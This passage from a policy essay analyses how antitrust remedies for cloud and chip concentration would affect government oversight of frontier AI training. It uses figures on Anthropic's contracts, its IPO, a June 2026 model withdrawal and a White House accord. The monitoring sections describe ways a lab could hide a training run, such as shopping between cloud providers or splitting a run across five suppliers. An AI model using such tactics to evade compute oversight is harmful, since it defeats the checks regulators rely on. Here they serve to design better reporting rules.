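The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule would stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on shipping chips. In practice, the rule gives cloud companies a strong reason to find out who their large customers are, as Heim and colleagues wanted. But it depends on where a customer is based, not on what the customer is training, so an American lab could train a dangerous model without triggering it.

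The rule could also increase concentration. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters if the exporter reports the sale. Amazon could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian cloud company could. That makes it easier for the United States to monitor the chips and harder for local companies to compete with the hyperscalers.

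### Three holders or twenty

People who fear dispersal often argue that a government can watch three companies more reliably than twenty. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance for each holder that it either obeys a limit on training or the inspectors catch it. If the holders act independently, the chance that none slips through is

0.95³ = 0.86 with three holders, and 0.95²⁰ = 0.36 with twenty.

To get back to 86 percent with twenty holders, the inspectors would have to raise the figure for each one from 95 to 99.2 percent. Hiring more inspectors in proportion to the number of holders would not be enough if it only kept each figure at 95 percent. However, inspectors spend their time on chips and buildings, and changing the owners doesn't add more of either. If twenty companies share the chips that three used to own, each has less to inspect, so the same staff could examine each company more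 thoroughly.

The example also treats every breach as equally serious. Suppose that the holders share 6 million chips equally, and that each has a 5 percent chance of evading oversight and hiding all its chips. The expected number of hidden chips is then 300,000, whether there are three holders or twenty. With three, breaches are rarer but each involves 2 million chips. With twenty, each involves 300,000, which is fewer than any of the five large American labs used in December 2025 but still five times as many as a run of 10²⁶ operations needs. Dispersal is therefore worse if a modest cluster is enough to do great harm, and may be better if only the very largest clusters are dangerous.

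Real holders also differ in size, and no remedy under discussion would turn three large ones into twenty. At a cutoff of half a million H100-equivalents, eight companies own or use enough compute to count as holders. The chance that none of the eight evades oversight is 66 percent. If separation split each of the three hyperscalers into two companies above the cutoff, there would be eleven holders and the chance would fall to 57 percent. This loss is real, but much smaller than the drop from 86 to 36 percent in going from three holders to twenty.

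The failures are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose there is a 4 percent chance that the inspectors' method has a flaw that every holder exploits, and that otherwise each holder has a 1 percent chance of evading the inspectors. Each holder still has about a 95 percent chance of either complying or being caught. But the chance that none evades the inspectors is now 93 percent with three holders and 79 percent with twenty. The number of holders therefore matters less than it would if failures were independent, and the quality of the inspectors' method matters more.

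Growth in the chip supply may add more holders of compute than any remedy does. Epoch AI estimates that at least 12 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, enough for 200 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations. A government that kept its threshold at 10²⁶ operations would have to watch more companies each year, even if it imposed no remedy.

### Pressure on a few companies

All this assumes that the regulator is independent and uses its powers lawfully. Concentration can undermine both. A government that runs its own services on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds can't credibly threaten to shut either of them down. The companies also know more about large clusters than most officials do, so they may end up writing the rules.

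Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes this danger in the executive order on AI that President Trump signed in June 2026. The order directed officials to work with AI developers to design a "voluntary framework" for testing frontier models, and it mentioned no other group. The government and the developers would also choose "trusted partners" to receive models early, but the order gave no criteria for choosing them. Established labs might welcome such a system if it kept newcomers out.

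Ten days after the order, the government put heavy pressure on one of those labs, Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke by phone to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, officials told Anthropic to fix a weakness in the safeguards of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, or withdraw them. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) gives conflicting accounts of 12 June. An official described hours of talks early that day, while a source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the company got 90 minutes to act and no details of the threat. At about 5:30 p.m. the government sent a letter placing both models under export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the controls barred all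 foreign nationals from using the models, including those employed by Anthropic. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

The department invoked its existing power to control exports of sensitive technology, but it acted before the government could have set up the testing process in Trump's order, as Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out. The order also stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited until July for approval to release it widely. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the request was voluntary in name only because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's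 *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank more sympathetic to the administration's aims, also calls the arrangement a licensing regime. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

None of this required control of Anthropic's chips. Control of compute would have given the government even more power, because orders to Amazon, Google and SpaceX could have stopped most of Anthropic's research as well as its service to customers. If there were many suppliers and labs, officials would have to make the same demand of each, and at least one would probably challenge it in court. Dispersing compute therefore protects against government abuse but also hinders careful oversight.

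The Center for American Progress accepts that the June action may have been justified and that speed is valuable in a real emergency. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Such a law would address the abuse more directly than a break-up would, and would still let the government act quickly.

### How each remedy would change oversight

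Easier switching helps a customer that one cloud company has refused. Suppose a lab hiding a problem applies to eight cloud companies in turn, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of missing it. The lab has a 34 percent chance of finding one that accepts it. If the first company to refuse could warn the others, the chance would be close to 5 percent. Cloud companies that agreed among themselves to refuse a customer might break antitrust law, so a regulator should keep the list of refused customers and hear their appeals.

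A lab could also split one training run between several suppliers. Five companies could each host a fifth of a run of 10²⁶ operations in turn, and none would see the whole. The work could move between them quickly, since a model with a trillion parameters takes less than three minutes to transfer at 100 gigabits a second. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies report how fast a customer is using compute as well as the total. Each of the five would then notice a customer using 60,000 chips, even if it stayed for only 18 days. The companies would also have to report in the same format so that a regulator could add up their figures.

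Bans on exclusivity create the same need. Microsoft could see nearly all of OpenAI's computing while it was OpenAI's only cloud provider, but now Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon each see part of it. A neutrality duty wouldn't reduce what a regulator can see, as long as it let cloud companies turn away dangerous customers.

Separation has the least predictable effect. When Google's cloud business hosts Gemini, Google is in effect checking itself. An independent cloud company would have no model to protect and no reason to report a competing lab just to slow it down. But it would make its money by selling capacity, and a frontier lab might be its largest customer. OpenAI already accounts for about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue, and its share would be larger at a separate Azure. A company in that position might be lenient with customers, like the vehicle inspection stations in New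 York and Chile that passed more faulty cars when drivers could easily go elsewhere. Sending usage records to the regulator automatically would be safer than letting the cloud company decide what looked suspicious.

Amazon's part in the June withdrawal leaves open which kind of company would be the better inspector. Amazon stood to lose from the withdrawal as a shareholder in Anthropic and to gain from it as the maker of the competing Nova models. Its call to Bessent is evidence that an investor will sometimes report a lab it partly owns, though the lab might understandably distrust the report. A separate cloud company would have fewer mixed motives, but without its own model researchers it might find it harder to recognise a flaw in someone else's model.

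Ramzanali's blueprint exempts compute that a company doesn't rent out, which would also leave a gap in oversight, because no outside supplier would be watching those chips. Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company should not be able to escape the rules by calling its computing internal. If separation encouraged labs to build their own data centres, government inspectors would have to do the work that cloud companies do in Heim and colleagues' plan.

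Remedies in the chip market would give governments more suppliers to collect sales records from. Counting the chips would still be manageable, since Nvidia, AMD and Google all rely on TSMC to make them. Cheaper chips would be a more serious problem, because the stock of compute would grow faster once factories expanded.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models why growing chip stocks matter for a pause agreed between two countries. One country starts six months ahead, and both stop developing more capable models but keep adding chips. If the trailing country secretly restarts, the extra chips let it catch up sooner. Catching up takes 12 months if it restarts at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it restarts after two years. The leading country then has less time to respond, so inspectors have to detect a breach sooner, which costs more. The agreement is worthwhile only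 while the necessary monitoring costs no more than either country gains from the pause.

In Gan's example, that point comes after 18.9 months. If both countries also commit to matching amounts of safety research, the agreement can last 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. All of these are far shorter than the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed. The numbers come from an illustrative scenario in which compute doubles every six months, so the direction of each effect is more reliable than the exact number of months.

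The balance of compute between the two countries also matters. If the trailing country had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A break-up that delayed American data centres while China kept building would narrow the gap in compute.

Doubling the cost of monitoring makes Gan's agreement unworkable from the start, so a remedy that scatters compute could undermine such an agreement. But the cost depends heavily on where the chips are. Inspectors would have more buildings to visit if a remedy created ten new cloud companies with their own sites, but not if it transferred an existing data centre from Google to an independent company.

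## Judging the effect on safety-focused labs that depend on cloud companies

A remedy that separates cloud companies from labs would also affect safety-focused labs, which say that reducing the dangers of AI is a main purpose. Anthropic, the clearest case, rents nearly all its compute from companies that build competing models. It described those arrangements in its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public in November 2026.

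Epoch AI found in February 2026 that compute makes up most of AI companies' spending. Anthropic's accounts show that it spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, about 56 percent of its operating costs.

### Who funds Anthropic and who supplies it

Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft make up 31 percent of this total. Anthropic owes these payments even if it doesn't use the machines. According to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, it can end each of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously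 breaches it and fails to fix the breach. However, Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers.

The table combines these terms with the investment promises that Fortune (2026) lists for Microsoft and Nvidia. It also includes the stakes that Anthropic projected for after the offering, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The consultation rights are those the CMA found in 2024.

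| Company | Investment | Further funding | Compute Anthropic must buy | Stake and rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $8 billion by January 2025, about $5 billion in April 2026 | Up to $15 billion, released as Anthropic reaches compute milestones | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 | 14.7%, generally without votes; consultation and first notice of a change of control |
| Google | $2.55 billion by January 2025, about $10 billion in March 2026, about $10 billion more agreed for November | Up to $20 billion until 2030, less up to $10 billion for the November purchase | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | 13.7%, generally without votes; consultation |
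| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion promised in late 2025 | None reported | At least $44.9 billion by mid-2033 | A shareholding of unreported size |
| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion promised in late 2025, plus a share of the November placement | None reported | Anthropic rents Nvidia chips through other companies | Non-voting shares from the placement |

Amazon's projected stake is above the 12 percent cap in its agreement, but Amazon can waive the cap.

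SpaceX may have the most power to disrupt Anthropic, although the filings don't show that it has invested in the company. Anthropic has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceX into 2029. Once SpaceX has delivered all of it, Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as its average monthly spending on all compute from July to September. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice.

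### Pressure to grow

Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, according to the Fortune article *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Many of its customers can cut back or leave with little notice. Google can also defer part of its funding for Anthropic if the company misses revenue targets.

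The pressure is well documented, but whether it has made Anthropic less careful is much harder to establish. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that it has, because Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy (which ties safety measures to what its models can do) in several steps, each at a higher valuation. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones, and SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

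The timing is weak evidence because Anthropic's valuation rose so steadily that almost any series of changes would have come at higher and higher valuations. From the start, the policy also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers did not match them. Competition between labs could therefore explain the changes even if no cloud company had invested.

The contracts also discourage a pause in research less than their size suggests. Gan quotes the filing, in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". If Anthropic stopped training new models for three months, it would still owe about $17 billion, but it could use the chips to serve customers or study safety. Anthropic warns that some machines might suit those uses badly. The bigger loss would probably be customers who left for a lab that kept training.

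### Power over chips, sales and policy

Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that help them compete with it, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Lawyers write such warnings to cover anything that might happen, so the warning is not evidence that suppliers have done either. The FTC's study found a startup that waited longer for chips, but there is no known case of Amazon or Google withholding compute from Anthropic to punish it or to help their own models. Both also own shares in Anthropic and would lose money on them if it did badly.

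Cloud companies also have power over Anthropic because they sell Claude. About 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $14.6 billion, came through their marketplaces. A separation law as broad as Ramzanali's sample bill could therefore cut off a large part of Anthropic's income, although many customers would presumably buy from Anthropic directly.

Anthropic is trying to depend less on cloud companies. Its software can move work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it will also lease data centres that partners build and manage for it, paying $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Broadcom, which helps Google design its chips, has offered up to $42 billion of financing. The plan would make Anthropic less dependent on companies that compete with it, but it would still depend on the few companies that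 design and make chips.

The best documented example of a supplier influencing policy is Amazon's phone call to the Treasury Secretary before the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. Amazon used its access to officials and did not need shareholder votes or control over chips. Forcing it to sell its Anthropic shares would not have removed that access.

A lab might also avoid voicing opinions its suppliers dislike. This would be hard to detect, though at least one public episode is evidence against it. In January 2026, two months after Nvidia promised to invest in Anthropic, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced chips to China, which Nvidia wanted to do, with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

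### Compute for safety research

Safety researchers compete for chips with colleagues whose work brings in money. OpenAI promised in 2023 to spend 20 percent of the compute it had secured on controlling very capable AI. Jan Leike, who helped lead that work, resigned in May 2024 and said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. His complaint was about OpenAI's priorities and doesn't show that Microsoft, its cloud provider, caused the shortage.

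Anthropic does not publish how much compute its safety researchers get. It spent about $9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, of which $2.4 billion went to serving paying customers. The other 73 percent covers capability research, safety research and internal use together, so an outsider cannot tell whether dependence on cloud companies has reduced the safety share.

Gan modelled where more compute for safety should come from. In the main case, taking it from customers early in the takeoff period lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, and customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received in that period. But once a lab uses more than about 64 percent of its compute for capability research, taking the extra compute from that research is a smaller sacrifice than taking it from customers, because a cut to such a large budget delays new models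 less. Anthropic may be above that level, depending on how much of the 73 percent is safety research and internal use.

The model uses a rival only to set a deadline, so it leaves out the main reason a lab might refuse to move chips out of capability research. A lab that did so would risk losing its place at the frontier, and with it the revenue that pays for the chips. Lower minimum payments would ease this pressure a little. A future inquiry could cover how much compute safety teams receive, which the FTC's and CMA's inquiries did not.

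### The Google search case

One authority did try to make a cloud company sell its stake in Anthropic. In August 2024 a federal court found that Google had illegally monopolised internet search. That November the Justice Department and a group of states proposed that Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies that might compete with search, including Anthropic. People were starting to ask chatbots questions they would once have typed into Google, and owning a stake in a competitor gives Google a way to influence it.

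Anthropic objected, telling the court in February 2025 that losing Google's investment would give an advantage to OpenAI and Microsoft. The argument was obviously in Anthropic's interest, but it was reasonable. Buyers pay less when they know the seller has to sell, and a low price for Google's stake in Anthropic would have made it harder for Anthropic to sell new shares.

On 7 March 2025 the department withdrew the demand. It said evidence gathered since November showed that a ban on AI investments could have unintended consequences, and it asked only for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta let Google keep Chrome but barred exclusive distribution contracts, including for Gemini, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. Google kept its AI stakes. It appealed in January 2026, and the department and most of the states appealed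 in February. The demand is unlikely to return, because the department dropped it before the trial on remedies.

So nobody learned what a forced sale would have done to Anthropic, and the result would be different now. Radar Digital's *Anthropic surpasses SpaceX with record IPO of US$ 81.3 billion* (2026) values Anthropic at $1.5 trillion at the offering price. Google's projected 13.7 percent would be worth about $205 billion, more than twice what the public paid for shares in November. Google would need several years to sell that much without depressing the price.

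Selling Google's stake in Anthropic would also create a large new group of voting shareholders, because Google's shares have no votes but would generally gain them when an unrelated buyer took over. If an authority forced the sale but let Google keep its cloud business and Gemini, Google would still supply Anthropic with chips and compete with it, but would no longer gain from its success. Google could then have less reason to treat Anthropic well.

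### What the public offering changed

Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, including an extra allotment for the banks that ran the sale, according to Anthropic (2026). That comes to $93.5 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reports that seven technology companies also took part in a private sale of non-voting shares planned at $26 billion. Most of the combined total of roughly $119.5 billion went to Anthropic, which already had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments.

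This weakens the objection that Anthropic made in 2025. A lab that can raise so much from the public does not need Google's money to survive, so an authority could now restrict cloud companies' investments with less fear of leaving the lab short of money. That doesn't hold for a young lab with nothing to sell. The cloud companies also remained investors after the offering, since Google and Nvidia were among the private buyers.

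It did even less to reduce Anthropic's dependence on its suppliers for chips. The money would cover about 13 percent of Anthropic's commitments, and most of it will go to the same suppliers. Anthropic can't simply spend it on chips elsewhere, because short-term compute costs much more than compute under long contracts. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, which was a main reason for its $567 million operating loss.

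New shareholders will want profits, but they have little formal power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters through a company of their own. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

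Each of these protections has limits. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. The duty to balance interests lets directors put safety ahead of profit but rarely requires them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce that duty, so a member of the public harmed by Anthropic's models could not. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

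Investors can still press the company through the share price. A fall would make it more expensive to raise money and reduce the value of employees' shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the public-benefit duty might lead some investors to pay less. The final price was above the range Anthropic first proposed (Stanciuc, *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever*, 2026), so the duty did not deter many of them. They may have accepted that caution would cost them money, or they may not have expected it to.

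OpenAI's experience suggests that a supplier can matter more in a crisis than the voting rules. Microsoft had no vote when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but it could offer all the staff jobs and chips, and it had some influence on Altman's return. OpenAI later promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's services, close to the $276 billion that Anthropic owes three cloud companies. Anthropic's trustees would face a similar problem if they dismissed its leaders, but both the trustees and the staff would have several suppliers to choose from.

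### Would protecting a careful lab make AI safer?

If Anthropic makes the whole industry more careful, an authority has a reason to avoid remedies that would weaken it. The main evidence for this influence is that other labs have copied Anthropic. It published its scaling policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable ones within eight months. The British government was also asking labs for such policies at the time, so Anthropic deserves only part of the credit. Anthropic's supporters also argue that researchers need access to the most capable models to find out how they fail, and that governments listen more to a lab that builds them.

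Critics reply that a careful lab at the frontier is still one more lab in the race. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company", accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its promise to pause even if other labs did not. They had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signers include both safety researchers and people who want faster progress, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

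Some of the criticism comes from inside the labs. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September and warned that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives". Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 filing to mean that Anthropic plans to build AI that improves AI and will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

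Both sides could be right about Anthropic and still disagree about a remedy. The statement judges Anthropic against a standard of safety, but an authority has to compare Anthropic with the companies that would get its chips and customers. If Anthropic lost its SpaceX data centres, the chips would go to Grok. Someone who thinks Anthropic is unsafe might still think that this would be worse for safety.

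In Gan's model of racing labs, the risk is 53 percent with two labs and 57 percent with three if the third slows to the pace of the common rule. Adding a third lab therefore raises the risk slightly even if that lab is very restrained, and raises it much more if the lab races. Given these results, a careful lab can justify taking part only by doing something the model leaves out, such as sharing safety discoveries, or by helping to bring about a common rule.

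Jensen and colleagues' results on subsidies are a little more favourable, but mainly for a lab that is much more cautious than its rivals. An authority would need to know how much more cautious the lab is, and a company's stated mission is poor evidence of that. Decisions to give something up for safety are better evidence, and Anthropic may soon face one. It told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. Crossing that threshold should trigger further safety measures, at a time when Anthropic must pay its suppliers nearly $70 billion within a year.

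## Writing safety conditions into a remedy and checking its results

Before it acts on compute, an authority probably can't determine how careful Anthropic or any other lab is. But it can write its order so that chips, model files and customer records stay protected whoever ends up owning them, and it can state in advance what would show that the remedy had failed.

### From a complaint to an order

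1. Name the power that the remedy should reduce, and over whom.
2. Choose the mildest remedy that would reach it.
3. Estimate how the remedy would change the number of frontier developers, the number of frontier compute holders and the price of compute.
4. Attach safety terms.
5. Set a review date and the readings that would count as failure.

Suppose a startup complains that Amazon's cloud makes it wait for chips while Amazon's own Nova team gets them at once. A neutrality duty with an audited queue might shorten the wait, so the authority should consider it before separation. Lower egress fees or a cap on Amazon's stake in Anthropic would not shorten it. But if the authority has no engineers who can audit the queue, separation may be the mildest remedy that would work.

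Suppose the duty would get the startup 100,000 H100-equivalents. That is enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but only a fifth of the 500,000 needed to count as a frontier compute holder. The authority would therefore forecast at most one more frontier developer, no additional frontier compute holders and no change in price. If the complaint were about Nvidia tying its chips to its cables, the main concern would be the estimated price of compute.

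The first review should come after about a year because the world's stock of compute is growing quickly. If it kept tripling annually, as it did in 2025, it would be nine times as large after two years. A test of market power should use a company's share of all compute, which adjusts for this growth. But a safety duty should use an absolute amount, because a cluster that can train a dangerous model can still do so when other clusters get bigger.

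### Terms for the order

| Subject | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Model weights | The new company may not hold a lab's weights until an independent assessor confirms that its security is at least as good as the seller's |
| Customer identification | The seller hands over its identity records for all large customers on the day of the sale, and the new company keeps them up to date |
| Refusals | A provider may refuse or limit access to prevent a specific danger if it documents the danger and holds its own products to the same standard |
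| Buyers | The authority approves each buyer after checking its owners, finances, technical skill and plans for the chips |
| Continuity | Compute contracts pass to the new owner with the same price, volume and priority, and the seller may not remove chips before the sale |

Anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, has the model. In a break-up, the weights could stay on the same machines while the security staff and the logs of who opened which files stay with the former parent company. The parent would need to keep providing security for a while, so a ban on shared staff as strict as the one in Ramzanali's blueprint needs a temporary exception for security work.

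Screening buyers can conflict with the purpose of a divestiture, because the companies with the most money and experience are the other hyperscalers. If Microsoft bought Google's cloud, the concentration index would rise by 2 × 19 × 16 = 608 points, to at least 1,954 on the shares for the third quarter of 2026. American agencies would presume such a merger to be harmful. Spinning the business off to shareholders avoids the search for a buyer, though the authority should still vet the new company's managers and anyone with a large block of votes.

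The continuity term should last as long as a lab takes to switch compute providers. OpenAI was apparently still moving to Azure 17 months after agreeing to, but the blueprint allows only 12 months before its ban takes effect. The term should also cover a seller that chooses to close its rental business rather than sell it. Otherwise SpaceX could respond to a separation law by taking back the chips it rents to Anthropic.

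### When safety becomes an excuse

AT&T's history shows how a dominant firm can use a safety exception to keep out competitors. For decades AT&T forbade customers to attach other companies' equipment to its telephones, saying the equipment might harm the network. It even objected to the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private. A federal appeals court ruled for the cup's maker in 1956, and in 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) struck down the wider ban. AT&T then required customers to rent a protective device from it before connecting a competitor's equipment. In the 1970s the FCC replaced that requirement with a published technical standard that any manufacturer could meet.

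A cloud company could do much the same. It might call a competing lab's security inadequate, demand months of testing that its own model team never went through, or ask for technical details that would help that team. Microsoft could refuse to connect another company's assistant to Word on the grounds that the assistant might leak documents.

The approach the FCC eventually took suits AI fairly well. The provider would publish its safety standard in advance and apply it to its own products. In an emergency, it could cut off a customer immediately, but it would have to send its evidence to an outside reviewer within, say, three days and restore access after two weeks unless the reviewer agreed with the cutoff. The reviewer should be able to see secret evidence and order a narrower restriction, such as blocking one feature. Fines should apply only to refusals made in bad faith, because providers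 fined for every mistaken refusal would accept customers they had good reason to fear.

Records of refusals can also show whether a cloud company refuses its competitors more often than other customers. Suppose it refuses 2 percent of ordinary customers on safety grounds, but 5 of the 50 that compete with its own models. If it treated both groups alike, the chance of five or more refusals among the 50 would be only about 0.3 percent. This check works for small developers, but there are too few frontier labs for it, so the reviewer would have to judge each refusal of a frontier lab on its evidence.

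### What labs may agree among themselves

An order against Amazon or Google binds only that company. Terms that cover every lab must come from a law or from an agreement among the labs, and competition law limits such agreements. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains the limits under US law.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. A lab that pauses alone has made no agreement, so it does not violate Section 1. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as per se illegal, meaning that they condemn them without examining their effects. They weigh the effects of most other agreements under the rule of reason.

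| Form of cooperation | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labs test each other's models or report accidents to each other | Low | Would probably pass the rule of reason |
| Labs exchange release dates or access to unreleased models | Higher | Each could learn the others' commercial plans |
| One auditor tests every lab, and each promises to pause when any lab's model fails | High, with an arguable defence | One lab's failure restricts another's output |
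| Labs sign a contract to pause together | High | Looks like an agreement to restrict output |
| Labs agree on minimum prices to pay for safety work | High | Price fixing, whatever the motive |
| A law makes every lab pause | None | The labs are obeying the law |

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their safety tests on the other's public models, a form of cooperation near the top of this table. All three joint pauses in the table come from a scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, in which every lab stops work on similar models when one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Using a shared auditor is legally safer than a contract between the labs because objective tests leave the labs less room to collude, but Felstead does not assume that this defence would succeed.

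The rule of reason may also help less than it seems to. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because it said cheap engineering would be dangerous. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that this case may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Labs that test models together can answer that testing makes better products, which benefits competition, but that argument is much weaker for an agreement to release nothing.

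Some labs already face such a claim. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would not wait for one, and the next day an OpenAI executive confirmed it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that they had agreed to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs would still have to prove an agreement to restrain competition, and talks about safety could fall well short of that.

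Felstead proposes several ways to reduce the risk:

- Congress could widen the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees the rule of reason for joint research and lets partners who notify the government limit damages to actual losses instead of triple. The Act excludes restrictions on supplying a product, so a pause would need a new exception, limited in time and open to review.
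- Congress could copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. A draft bill on AI risks would do this for "information or assistance", which may not cover a promise to pause.
- The Justice Department and the FTC could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. The old guidelines generally presumed cooperation lawful if the partners had no more than 20 percent of the market, a limit of little use to the leading labs.
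- A lab could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue.

The last two are quicker but don't bind private plaintiffs, and the department can change its mind after sending a letter. Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance, and one warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Miller also thinks, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. They are probably right about testing and accident reports, but for a limit on pace, a law imposing it would protect the labs better than any letter.

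AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, but officials have been unsympathetic. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The suspicion is reasonable even if the labs are sincere, because leading labs that set the terms of their own slowdown could choose terms that stopped newcomers from catching up.

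### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Nvidia and five model developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

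The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start". Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although both develop models and own a great deal of compute. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, so they need to keep prices and release dates off the agenda.

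Gan's model of racing labs predicts that the accord will not slow them, because each lab would still gain as much from speeding up. If audits persuaded every lab to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, the labs would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving no compute for customers. The model allows this because it leaves out revenue from customers, so it probably overstates the increase in capability research. If audits instead made safety research 25 percent more productive, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept their old speed, but they would speed up, bringing it to 66 percent.

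So the accord could make AI safer without slowing its development. That prediction would change if auditors could stop a lab from training or releasing a model, because a failed audit would then delay the lab. The accord doesn't give auditors that power, and turning its four layers into law wouldn't either.

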